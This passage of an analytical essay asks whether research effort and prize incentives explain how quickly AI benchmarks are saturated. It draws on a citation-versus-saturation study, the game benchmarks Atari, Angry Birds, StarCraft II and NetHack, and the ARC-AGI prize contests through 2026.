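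Age may also explain less of the link between citations and saturation than the phrase "after controlling for age" implies. The average index was 0.51 for benchmarks under two years old, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for those over five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant. A variable that is only weakly related to saturation cannot explain much of the link. Suppose age has a correlation of 0.15 with saturation and 0.5 with citations. Controlling for age would then reduce a raw correlation of 0.26 between citations and saturation only to 0.22. On those numbers, the link was already weak before controlling for age, and it was insignificant more because of the small sample than because of age.

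Akhtar and colleagues also regressed the index on all the benchmark properties together, which explained about 88% of its variation. Age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors, and measures of popularity added little once age was included. However, the index itself depends partly on test size, so some of the explained variation comes from the formula. The earlier example, with scores of 92% and 88%, has an index of 0.84 on a test of 400 items but would have an index of 0.49 on a test of 6,400.

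#### Which benchmarks were in the sample

The choice of benchmarks limits the result more than the statistics do. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five of the documents and had a reasonably current leaderboard with several models, then added some benchmarks of underrepresented kinds, such as multilingual ones.

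These rules make sense for studying saturation, because nobody can compute the index without scores. But they exclude most neglected benchmarks, where interest should matter most. If the first few serious attempts make the biggest difference, a benchmark that already appears in five companies' reports is well past that point. The comparison is mainly between well-known and very well-known benchmarks, so it would miss any effect of going from no teams working on a benchmark to three.

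The sample also consists of tests for language models, which developers can easily run on every new model. A null result for MMLU or GSM8K is therefore weak evidence about a game that needs a special interface and months of training.

#### What age stands for

Controlling for age is only appropriate if age is separate from effort. Suppose every benchmark attracts 20 teams a year. A two-year-old benchmark has then had 40 team-years of work, and a six-year-old one 120. In this case, age measures accumulated effort perfectly, and citations add no information. Controlling for age would therefore remove the effect the test was meant to find, even if effort alone determines when benchmarks are solved.

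Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed target gradually brings the top systems' scores closer together. They call this "cumulative exposure", but note that their analysis does not identify the cause. If they are right, the total interest a benchmark has received over the years matters, and its popularity at one moment is a poor measure of that total.

But the correlation with age could equally reflect difficulty. Test makers usually aim for problems that are hard for the models of their own time, so a benchmark from 2018 is easier for a model from 2025 than one written in 2024. General-purpose models would then do well on old benchmarks whether or not anyone had worked on them specifically.

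Citations are also a poor proxy for effort. Of the 365 citing papers that Ott and colleagues read, only a small fraction reported any result on the benchmark they cited, and fewer than 4% set a record. Noise this large in a measure pulls its correlations towards zero, so even a strong effect of actual effort could produce a correlation of 0.22 or less.

#### What the index measures

Finally, the study includes only scores from one point in time, not the dates when AI solved each benchmark. A benchmark that AI solved within a year of its release can therefore have the same index as one that took five years, even though forecasters want to explain that difference in time.

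LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to keep its questions out of training data, had an index of 0.99 when the best models scored only about 79%. By contrast, BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, remained unsaturated despite years of exposure.

Interest can change the index without any change in skill, because the gap between the best and fifth-best systems tends to shrink as more systems join a leaderboard. If abilities are normally distributed, the expected gap is about 1.9 standard deviations with six systems and about 0.9 with 50, so the larger leaderboard looks more saturated. Most of the 60 benchmarks had scores from only five to seven recent, highly capable models. This limits the effect, but it also means that a single missing model can change the index a lot.

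The study suggests that citation counts and mentions in model releases add little to a forecast for a well-known language benchmark once its age is known. It can't show whether a neglected benchmark would be solved quickly if researchers worked on it.

### Progress also attracts interest

All five studies face the problem of reverse causation, in which progress on a benchmark leads people to work on it. The European Commission notes that the more influential a benchmark becomes, the more careers and project funding may depend on good results on it. A striking score also attracts other teams to the benchmark. The number of researchers and their scores would therefore rise together even if the newcomers contributed nothing.

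Teams can also respond to progress they expect. When a new method makes a benchmark look feasible, researchers move to it just before the score rises. Effort then precedes progress, but the method caused both. Once the benchmark is solved, researchers leave, so a year later it has a high score and hardly any active teams. The correlation between interest and progress may therefore be positive, zero or negative, depending on when it is measured.

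A better study would follow many benchmarks year by year and measure effort before the results it may have caused. In its simplest form, it would estimate

gain(b, t) = β · effort(b, t − 1) + d(b) + y(t) + error,

where gain(b, t) is the improvement on benchmark b in year t and effort(b, t − 1) is the work that went into it the year before. The term d(b) absorbs whatever makes one benchmark permanently harder than another, and y(t) absorbs advances that lift all benchmarks in the same year, such as the one in language processing in 2018 and 2019. What remains, β, is the extra gain that goes with extra effort.

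This still fails if teams move towards benchmarks that are about to be solved. To deal with that, a researcher needs changes in interest that are unrelated to difficulty. For example, a conference may adopt one of two similar tasks for its yearly contest, or a sponsor may withdraw for financial reasons. If progress is then faster on the chosen task than on the other, effort is a likely cause.

No existing collection has the measure of effort that the equation requires, but some leaderboards come close. METR (2026) recommends records with many contributors because their history gives a rough idea of how much human work each improvement took. Its example is the nanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to the same level of accuracy as fast as possible on the same hardware, eight H100 graphics processors. The history of contributions is public, and by April 2026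 four recent contributions were credited to AI agents.

A contest like this still mostly records successes, so it can't show how often people fail. One speedrun also gives only one value of d(b), so estimating the effect of research interest would take dozens of similar contests.

A much cheaper test for neglected benchmarks is to draw 100 at random from the 1,830 that had results from fewer than three dates, and run current general-purpose models on all of them. If the models immediately beat most of the old records, the flat curves reflected a lack of attempts rather than ability. Running archived models from each earlier year as well would show roughly when each benchmark became easy, and hence how long it then went without a serious attempt. Test items that leaked into the training data would make some benchmarks seem easier than they are, so the evaluator would need to write fresh items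 for at least part of the sample.

### Leaderboard data after Papers with Code

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut the site down in July 2025, so researchers can no longer extend the three studies that relied on it. Copies of its data survive, so others can still check the old results. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, introduced a page of trending papers as a successor, but the page helps readers find new papers and does not continue the archive of scores.

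Several projects now cover parts of what the site did. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of results from different sources, converted into one format. It includes tools for converting existing leaderboards, such as the one for the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and a program that checks each submission before it is added. The collection holds results for nearly 5,800 models on 633 benchmarks. Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, started to host benchmark results from research groups. Aaron and Risdal announced in *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* that anyone can now design, run and share a benchmark there.

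Akhtar and colleagues found that one benchmark may have several leaderboards with different set-ups and scoring criteria, so two scores under the same name may not be comparable. A common format addresses this weakness. Leshem Choshen, a senior leader of Every Eval Ever and a co-author of the study, expects discrepancies to emerge once all the results are in one place.

The new collections are less suited to measuring interest. Papers with Code linked each score to a paper, and through it to authors and institutions, which let Martínez-Plumed and colleagues identify communities and count their entries. A collection organised around models can show whether anyone has run the newest systems on a benchmark. But when one evaluator runs 200 models in a week, 200 scores appear even if no team has tried to solve the task. Using the number of results to measure effort therefore requires separating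 routine runs from serious attempts, and a score alone seldom carries enough information to do that.

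## Game-playing agents: Atari, Angry Birds, StarCraft and NetHack

Leaderboards seldom show who tried and failed, or what resources an attempt took. The records are fuller for some games, because contest organisers counted entrants and laboratories published how much training they used. Researchers have used Atari games, Angry Birds, StarCraft II and NetHack as AI benchmarks, with efforts ranging from student projects to years of work at one of the field's richest laboratories.

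### Atari

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, connected AI programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600, an early home games console, so that researchers could test one program on dozens of games. They took the 381 games listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They drew 50 of these at random as a test set and used five more games to tune their programs. The random draw prevented anyone from choosing test games that suited a favourite method.

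That made 55 games. The environment supported 61 by 2014, according to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), and labs later settled on a standard set of 57.

In the first tests, learning programs beat simple strategies such as pressing random buttons in 40 of the 55 Atari games. Bellemare and colleagues thought a few games, including Montezuma's Revenge, needed planning far beyond what their methods could do.

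Interest grew after 2015, when DeepMind's Deep Q-Network reached human-level scores in many Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the publicity that followed and the first workshop on the subject, also held in 2015. DeepMind kept working on the benchmark, and by early 2020 its R2D2 system had passed the human baseline in 52 games and MuZero in 51, but both often learned nothing in the remaining games.

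DeepMind covered the last few games with Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, introduced as the first learning agent to pass the human baseline in all 57. The score for each game is

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

so 0% is the level of random play and 100% is the human baseline.

The remaining games were hard for two reasons. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point, so a program that learns from points has nothing to learn from. In others, an action's consequences come much later. Skiing gives its only reward at the end of the run and adds five seconds for every missed gate, so it is hard for the program to learn which of its many earlier moves lost time.

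Agent57 combined several fixes for these problems. It received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it used separate networks to learn the value of that reward and the value of game points. It trained 32 strategies at once, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a controller chose which ones to practise in each game.

The strategies also differed in their discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The program multiplies a future reward by this factor once for every step before the reward arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, and with 0.9999 it counts for about 90%. Skiing needs the higher factor. R2D2 could already pass the human baseline in Skiing at 0.9999, but the same setting made it unstable across the full set of games. A team willing to tune a system for Skiing alone could therefore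 have passed the baseline earlier.

Agent57 passed the baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames of training but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that needed about 200 times less experience, which suggests that DeepMind's 2020 result relied partly on brute force.

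The human baseline is modest, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that it may understate what people can do. Its distance from perfect play also varies widely between games. In Skiing, the random score is −17,098, the human baseline −4,337 and the best possible score −3,272, so a perfect player would get a human-normalized score of only 108%. In Beam Rider, MuZero got 27,469%.

MuZero had higher mean and median scores than Agent57 across the 57 Atari games, even though it failed to reach human level in six of them. A lab that judged its agents by the median had little reason to work on those six, because a game stuck at zero barely affects the median. So researchers may have neglected some hard games even within one of the most popular benchmarks in AI.

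### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltered by structures of wood, ice and stone. Jochen Renz of the Australian National University organised an AI contest for the game in Sydney in 2012. The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine* reported that the 16 contestants had five weeks to write their programs, and that humans beat the programs.

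The contest became an annual event, usually held at a major AI conference. The organisers wanted an agent that could play new levels at least as well as the best human players. *Science Birds Novelty* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 60 teams had taken part. In each round, agents had 30 minutes to solve eight levels that no team had seen.

#### How close the agents came

Stephenson, Renz and colleagues (2018), in *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition*, report how the best agents did each year against people attending the host conference:

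| Year | Human players who did better than the best agent |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Half |
| 2014 | A third |
| 2015 and 2016 | At most an eighth |
| 2017 (harder levels) | 44 of 45 |

In 2017 the organisers made the levels for the human contest much harder and included some that required planning several shots ahead. The best agent solved three of the four levels and scored 73,540 points, while the best person scored 178,290. The collapse in 2017 therefore came from a change in the test, after fairly steady progress on ordinary levels from 2013 to 2016.

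This makes later statements about the game harder to interpret. Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023) write in *AI Birds* that agents have not come close to human performance or beaten average players. That fits the 2017 result but not the results from 2014 to 2016, when the best agent beat at least two-thirds of the people who played. Those people were conference visitors with ten minutes to play, not the best Angry Birds players in the world, so no agent came near the organisers' goal in any of these years.

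#### Who took part

Most entrants were small academic teams. BamBirds, an agent from the University of Bamberg that has won the contest three times, grew largely out of student projects and theses. The team's page lists 8 students for 2016 and 13 for 2017, with two coordinators each year.

The results also suggest that each entry represented little work. The organisers gave every team a "naive agent", which fires at a randomly chosen pig and ignores the rest of the level. On 42 levels that teams could practise on, it outscored six of the ten agents entered in 2017. Some of those six may have scored lower because they took longer to choose each shot, which left them fewer attempts within the time limit. Even so, agents that took a lot of work should rarely lose to the naive agent.

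Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University, competing alone, won in 2021 with a copy of the 2019 version of BamBirds, whose code was public. He had changed a parameter to make it explore more. His agent beat the Bamberg team's own new version by 257,330 points to 168,290 in the final, after losing to it by 270,200 to 312,910 in the previous round. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions* credits Lutalo with spotting a weakness in the team's agent. The reversal between the two rounds shows that luck also played a part.

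The field did receive funding, but for a different problem. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored the work of Xue and colleagues, who built a version of the game in which objects or rules change without warning. Six teams, including groups from ByteDance and the Palo Alto Research Center, entered a contest on it in 2021. They competed at noticing and adapting to the changes, which is a different skill from beating the best human players at the standard game.

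#### Deep learning

Deep learning had succeeded at Atari but did badly at Angry Birds. The deep-learning agent in the 2017 contest, from Beijing Normal University, scored zero in both of its rounds, although it had scored almost 1.4 million points on the 42 practice levels. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to those levels.

DQ-Birds, by Nikonova and Gemrot, did better. It used the same family of methods as DeepMind's 2015 Atari system and trained on about 115,000 game situations. On the first 21 levels of the original game, it lost to three of the four people it played against. In a later contest quarter-final, it solved three of eight levels and scored 185,869 points, while the best agent scored 405,260. The quarter-final was probably in 2018. Wolter and colleagues date it to 2017, but DQ-Birds is not among that year's ten entrants.

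Other learning-based teams did worse, and Wolter and colleagues report that these teams stopped entering. *Angry AI Birds* (2022), a blog post that repeats text from the contest's website, says that no deep-learning agent had reached the semi-finals.

#### Status in 2026

It is unclear whether the Angry Birds contest still runs. After the 2021 final, the Bamberg team expected another contest in 2022. *Enhanced Naive Agent in Angry Birds AI Competition via Exploitation-Oriented Learning*, a journal paper from June 2024, still describes it as annual since 2012, but papers often repeat such descriptions after an event has ended. No agent is known to have beaten the best human players on new levels.

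More recently, *DeepPHY* (2025) tested general-purpose vision-language models on Angry Birds levels. The best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 41.18% of them and non-expert humans solved 64.71%, which corresponds to 14 and 22 levels out of 34. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, a strategy game from 2010, players build an army and fight in real time without seeing most of the map. AI research on the game grew rapidly from August 2017, when DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, released an official interface for programs and a large collection of recorded human games. DeepMind's first learning agents could not beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

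Sixteen months later, in December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. AlphaStar had an advantage because it could observe all visible parts of the map at once, while a human player has to move a camera around. Komincz won a later live match against a version that had to use the camera.

In October 2019, DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a more restricted AlphaStar reached grandmaster level with all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Each learning agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. This level of play is well above the Atari standard but does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals. DeepMind then turned to other problems.

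The AlphaStar result came about two years after a large laboratory committed people and computing power to StarCraft, so it is the clearest case of a jump that followed a rise in interest. But the same commitment produced the interface and the recorded games. Earlier programmers lacked both these tools and money, and we can't tell from the timing which held them back.

Contests for the original StarCraft, released in 1998, continued on a much smaller scale. According to *tournament history*, a bot author's list of past results, the contest held each October at the AIIDE conference had between 9 and 13 entrants every year from 2020 to 2025. Bots play other bots in these contests, so the results don't show how the best of them would fare against professionals.

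### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon for every attempt and makes the player start over when the character dies. To win, a player has to go down about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and get out again. A winning game can take more than 100,000 steps, and many people never win.

Researchers released a version of NetHack for training AI in 2020 and held a contest the following year. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest, which ran for 144 days and offered $20,000 in prizes, paid for by Meta and DeepMind. It drew 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions, but only 28 entrants beat the organisers' sample agent. The number of registrations therefore greatly overstates the number of serious attempts.

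#### Hand-written bots against learned ones

Bots with hand-written rules took the top three places. The winning team, AutoAscend, wrote separate strategies for exploring, fighting, healing and eating, with rules for when one should interrupt another. For example, its bot ate fresh corpses until it was full, ate stored rations when it got hungry, and prayed when it was about to faint, though never twice within 500 turns. People can look up such rules in guides to the game, but a learning agent has to discover them from rewards that may arrive thousands of steps later.

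The best hand-written bot had a median score almost three times that of the best entry in the neural-network category, a hybrid in which a neural network controlled only the fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a more than fourfold gap between hand-written and neural agents in the same contest, probably because it leaves out hybrids.

No bot came near winning NetHack. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues call just above beginner level. Winning human runs average 6.98 million points.

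Some agents scored well in the contest without playing the game properly. Entrants knew that the median score would decide the ranking, so they concentrated on protecting weak characters. Some agents stayed in the safer upper levels of the dungeon, where many starved, and others stopped playing once they reached a certain score.

Piterbarg and colleagues later modified the winning bot to record which strategy it was using, and trained neural networks on its games. With these data and other changes, their agent's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier purely neural agents when it learned only from recorded games, and 25% higher when it could also learn by playing. They found that making the networks larger would not be enough to match the best hand-written bots.

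#### Progress with language models

BALROG, a more recent set of games for testing language models, scores NetHack agents by how deep they get in the dungeon and how much experience their character gains. It converts these into the share of human runs that went on to win from the same point. A score of 20% means that one in five human runs that got that far ended in a win. The agent's own chance of winning could be much lower if it plays much worse than those people from then on.

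Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the best previously published episode reached 20.6%. The four researchers, all at Duke University, gave general-purpose coding agents a complete log of the game so far and let them search it with code. The best single run reached 25.7%. When an agent could play the same dungeon five times and keep its log, the best episode reached 40.8%, but that figure is not comparable with the other two because the agent could remember where it had died and what lay ahead.

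The limit of 20,000 actions per episode may also keep scores down. Winning runs usually take tens of thousands of actions or more, so even an expert player would often run out before winning.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (September 2026) describes language agents that learn reusable skills as code, and trains them on NetHack. None of these NetHack results comes close to a win.

### Does interest explain the differences?

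| Game and year the AI challenge began | Main effort | Test environment | Standard for success | Best known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2012 | Years of work at DeepMind, and many other groups | Fast emulator; agents train on the games they play in the test | A human baseline in each of 57 games | Passed in all 57 in 2020 |
| Angry Birds, 2012 | More than 60 mostly academic teams | Closed game that runs in real time; new levels in every contest | The best human players | Not reached |
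| StarCraft II, 2017 | DeepMind, with the publisher's help | Official interface and recorded human games | The best human players | Above 99.8% of ranked players in 2019 |
| NetHack, 2020 | One contest with 483 registrants, then small research teams | Free, fast and cheap to run | Winning the game | No win; 25.7% progress in a single run |

The two games that a large laboratory pursued have much better results than the other two, as we would expect if research interest mattered. But the games also differ in difficulty, in how high the standard is and in how easy it is to run experiments on them.

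#### Different standards

Atari's human baseline is far lower than the standard in Angry Birds. If the organisers of the Angry Birds contest had required agents only to beat a typical player, they could have called the game solved in 2014, when the best agent beat two-thirds of the human participants. If they had also let agents train on the test levels, as Atari researchers do, the deep-learning agent that scored zero in 2017 would have had a respectable result. Part of the gap between the two games therefore comes from how each community defined success.

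#### Different difficulty

Atari games can be compared with the laboratory, program and environment held constant. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to learn Skiing but no more than 5 billion for each of the 51 games it learned first, a difference of at least 15 times. Research interest can't explain this difference. If anything, DeepMind worked hardest on the difficult games, since it chose ten of them to guide Agent57's design.

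NetHack is probably the hardest of the four games to win. People can learn Angry Birds in a few minutes, while NetHack players often study long guides before they win. But no laboratory is known to have made an effort on NetHack comparable to AlphaStar, so the low scores of AI agents on NetHack don't show how far a well-funded attempt would get.

#### Convenience

The third factor is how easily researchers can use the test environment, which largely determines the resources an attempt requires. NetHack required few. One team in the 2021 contest published a sample agent that could train in under 24 hours on a single consumer graphics card, with 480 copies of the game running in parallel.

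Angry Birds was harder to work on in comparison. The contest version ran in a web browser at normal speed, and playing one level took up to two or three minutes. Agents could not see the game's physics parameters, so they had to estimate how heavy or slippery objects were. The game's code was not open, and the BamBirds developers say they cannot share their game server publicly for legal reasons. Teams had only the 42 practice levels and no official level generator to make more. In 2017 the organisers had to double the contest computers' memory from 4 to 8 gigabytes to run the deep-learning agent.

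The effect of research interest shows in how much the agents trained. DQ-Birds learned from about 115,000 situations, while Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the baseline in Skiing. Although an Atari agent acts only once every few frames, Agent57 had more than 100,000 times as many decisions to learn from.

A rich laboratory could have used money to overcome most of this inconvenience. Suppose an agent needed 41 years of play, as Agent57 did in Skiing. A student team with five computers would need about eight years to collect that much in real time, while a laboratory running 1,000 copies of the game would need 15 days. The laboratory might also have negotiated access to the game's code, much as DeepMind worked with Blizzard on StarCraft II. Convenience therefore matters much less to a laboratory that has decided to solve the game than to the small teams that made up most of the Angry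 Birds contest.

Science Birds, an open-source clone of Angry Birds, has existed since 2014, and the version that Xue and colleagues released can generate an unlimited number of training levels. Researchers have therefore been able to train agents on millions of levels for several years, but no agent trained this way is known to have beaten the best human players. This suggests that the lack of levels and speed was not the only obstacle, although skills learned on the clone may not transfer perfectly to the original game.

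#### Interest as a result of the other factors

Convenience can attract researchers to a benchmark, as progress can. Atari attracted laboratories partly because one program could run on dozens of games through the same simple interface. The learning-based teams left Angry Birds after their agents failed, so the later lack of interest was partly a result of difficulty.

StarCraft II agents went from losing to the easiest built-in opponent to playing at grandmaster level in about two years once a large laboratory took the game on, so a poor record before such an effort is a weak predictor of how long a game will remain unsolved. Angry Birds has apparently never had an effort of that kind, so its record since 2012 is weak evidence of what AI could achieve there. But the four games differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how many years of delay came from neglect.

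Running current models on neglected benchmarks, as suggested earlier, would also work for Angry Birds. A well-equipped team could train a current learning agent on a few million generated levels in the open-source clone, then test it, several general-purpose models from late 2026 and expert human players on the same new levels under the contest's time limit. If either approach easily beat the experts, that would suggest the benchmark had gone unsolved because of neglect, while failure after a few months of serious work would suggest that it is hard.

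## Prizes and contests that brought in new entrants

A prize is a cleaner test of how interest affects progress than a comparison between games, because the task stays the same while the reward for working on it changes. If progress speeds up after the prize is announced, the extra effort may be a cause.

### Comparing progress before and after

The simplest estimate of a prize's effect is r₁ − r₀, where r₀ is the rate of progress before the prize and r₁ the rate afterwards. The estimate is right only if progress would have continued at r₀ without the prize. That is seldom a safe assumption in AI, because models, methods and chips all improve over the same period. A sponsor may also launch a prize when a benchmark starts to look solvable.

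A similar benchmark without a prize can remove part of this error. If g₀ and g₁ are its rates of progress in the same two periods, the estimate becomes

(r₁ − r₀) − (g₁ − g₀).

Suppose scores on the prize benchmark rose by 5 points a year before the prize and 30 points a year after it, while scores on the other benchmark rose by 5 points a year before the prize and 20 after it. The prize would then account for 10 of the extra 25 points a year.

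Often there is no good comparison benchmark. In that case, it helps to check how much the same model's score improves when someone puts more work into using it, and whether newcomers or established teams set the records.

### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. Chollet designed the puzzles so that memorised knowledge would help little. The official score for the first version came from 100 private puzzles, with two guesses at each.

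*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a history of the contests up to 2025, and the organisers announced the 2026 results on 4 December.

| Contest | Benchmark | Prize money | Teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | $20,000 | 913 | 20% |
| 2022 and 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | $100,000 each | – | 33% (2023) |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Over $1 million | 1,430 | 55.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | $1 million, most of it only for a score of 85% | 1,455 | 24% |
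| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | $700,000, with a guaranteed grand prize | 3,543 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Includes a $700,000 grand prize, unclaimed | 4,923 | 72.56% |

The prize pool in 2024 was at least 50 times that of 2020, but only 57% more teams entered. Teams may care more about whether a prize is certain to be awarded than about its size. In 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), $700,000 of the $1 million prize pool was available only to teams that reached 85%. For the 2026 contest on the same puzzles, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised the grand prize to the team with the top score because it was the benchmark's last year, and the number of teams more than doubled.

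#### Was it unsolved because few people tried?

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, set up the 2024 prize with Chollet. In Knoop and Chollet (2024), *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop called the benchmark "fairly obscure" and said that fewer than 10% of the AI researchers he met had heard of it. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, an outside commentary, says that most people in AI barely knew of the puzzles before the prize. The first goal in ARC Prize's (2024) launch announcement was to get more people working on frontier research.

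But the organisers thought obscurity was only part of the explanation. Their slogan was that AI needed new ideas, and they expected a large prize to test this, because it would quickly expose any easy solution. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Knoop asked Chollet why so few people knew of the puzzles. Chollet answered that researchers take up benchmarks that are already fairly tractable, and that one team's breakthrough then attracts the others. In his view, ARC-AGI was obscure because it was difficult. He added that the big laboratories had tried the puzzles, done badly and published nothing, so the public record understated the number of attempts.

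The 2020 contest is some evidence that the benchmark was neglected. The winning program searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and it scored 20%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the entries combined would have scored 49%. Nearly half of the puzzles were therefore within reach of 2020 methods, yet the record in 2023 was still only 33%. If the 49% counts a puzzle as solved whenever any entry solved it, it somewhat overstates what a contestant could have scored, because a contestant would have had to choose which answers to submit.

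#### The 2024 contest

When the prize launched in June 2024, the best score was 34%, up 14 points in about four years. Five months later it was 55.5%. Progress had gone from about 3.5 points a year to a pace of about 52, roughly 15 times as fast. (With 100 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the ratio is rough, but the acceleration is too large to be noise.)

New entrants explain little of that rise, however. MindsAI, which held the record before the prize, also set the new one. It used test-time training, in which a model continues to learn from the examples in each new puzzle before answering it. The record would have been the same without the other teams, unless the competition pushed MindsAI to work harder. The ARChitects had the next best score, 53.5%, and took first prize because MindsAI did not publish its solution as the rules required. The contest therefore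 produced a second team about as good as MindsAI, which would have limited the loss if MindsAI had not taken part.

Most of the other teams were not serious contenders. ARC Prize (2024) reported 921 teams three months into the contest, but only 17 had beaten the 26% scored by a program anyone could download, and four had reached 30%. The attempts formula should therefore use a number closer to four than to 921.

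The best evidence that effort mattered comes from a public leaderboard that the organisers ran outside the main contest, without its strict computing limits. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-4o there at 5% when asked directly for answers. Ryan Greenblatt got 43% from the same model by having it write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checking them against the examples. The 38 extra points therefore came from one person's idea and more computation, not from general progress in AI.

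#### Reasoning models

In December 2024, ARC Prize called five months of scrutiny of its puzzles, with $1 million on offer, "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist." That same month, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the public leaderboard's semi-private test. It was a reasoning model, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Its predecessor, o1-preview, had scored 18%.

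The organisers' inference was reasonable for methods that contestants could use. Entries had to run offline on modest hardware within 12 hours, and none came close to 85%. But a million dollars is a small incentive for a large laboratory, and the rule that winners must publish their solutions makes it smaller. An unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence of what such a laboratory can do in private.

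It is hard to tell how much the prize contributed to o3's score. Chollet had pointed out that the public puzzles were on GitHub, where companies collect training data, so the model had probably seen many puzzles of this kind. The publicity may also have influenced OpenAI's choice to report this benchmark. But the jump from 18% to 75.7% came with a new training method that also helped with mathematics and programming, and that method would probably have arrived at about the same time without the contest. The prize explains much of the rise from 34% to 55.5% in the contest, but much less of when AI solved the puzzles.

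#### ARC-AGI-2

The organisers released a harder set of puzzles in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports almost the same interest as the year before, with 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, and a winning score of 24% by a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA. That score isn't comparable with the 55.5% of 2024 because the test had changed.

The 2025 and 2026 contests used the same benchmark, and the winning score rose by 67 points while the number of teams grew by a factor of 2.4. The extra teams alone could not have caused a rise that large. If scores in 2025 had followed a bell curve with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of 1,455 teams would have scored about 24%, as happened, and the best of 3,543 would have scored about 25.4%. Real contest scores have a longer tail, with a few strong teams far ahead of the rest, so the extra teams may have added several times that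 1.4-point gain.

Better models are a more likely explanation. In July 2026, before the contest ended, Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's new model scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Contestants could not use it because they had no internet access, but the open models available to them had also been improving.

The contest's publishing rule also helped each year's teams start from the previous year's best work. The 2025 winners, for example, built on the ARChitects' 2024 program. Because knowledge accumulates this way, newcomers contribute more than the final standings show.

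Yi-Chia Chen, a newcomer, won the ARC Prize in 2026 with the Fields Model Initiative, a young Austrian non-profit. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says that four teams passed the 85% mark, so three would still have passed it without Chen.

#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A 30-day preview contest in the summer of 2025 used three private games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, the winner scored 12.58% and the runner-up 6.71%.

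The full benchmark followed in March 2026, with 135 games and $2 million in prizes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that untrained people had solved every game, while the best general-purpose model scored 0.37%. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. The square makes progress look more sudden than it is, since an agent that goes from four times the human number to the same number jumps from 6% to 100%.

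Even so, scores rose quickly. The best general-purpose model scored 7.8% in early July and 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% in the standard test set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The set-up had a large effect on scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model went from 7.8% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with an adapter of this kind. As with Greenblatt's programs, work on one benchmark raised the score by about 30 points without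 changing the model.

This works only if the extra software is general. With software hand-made for one familiar game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one.

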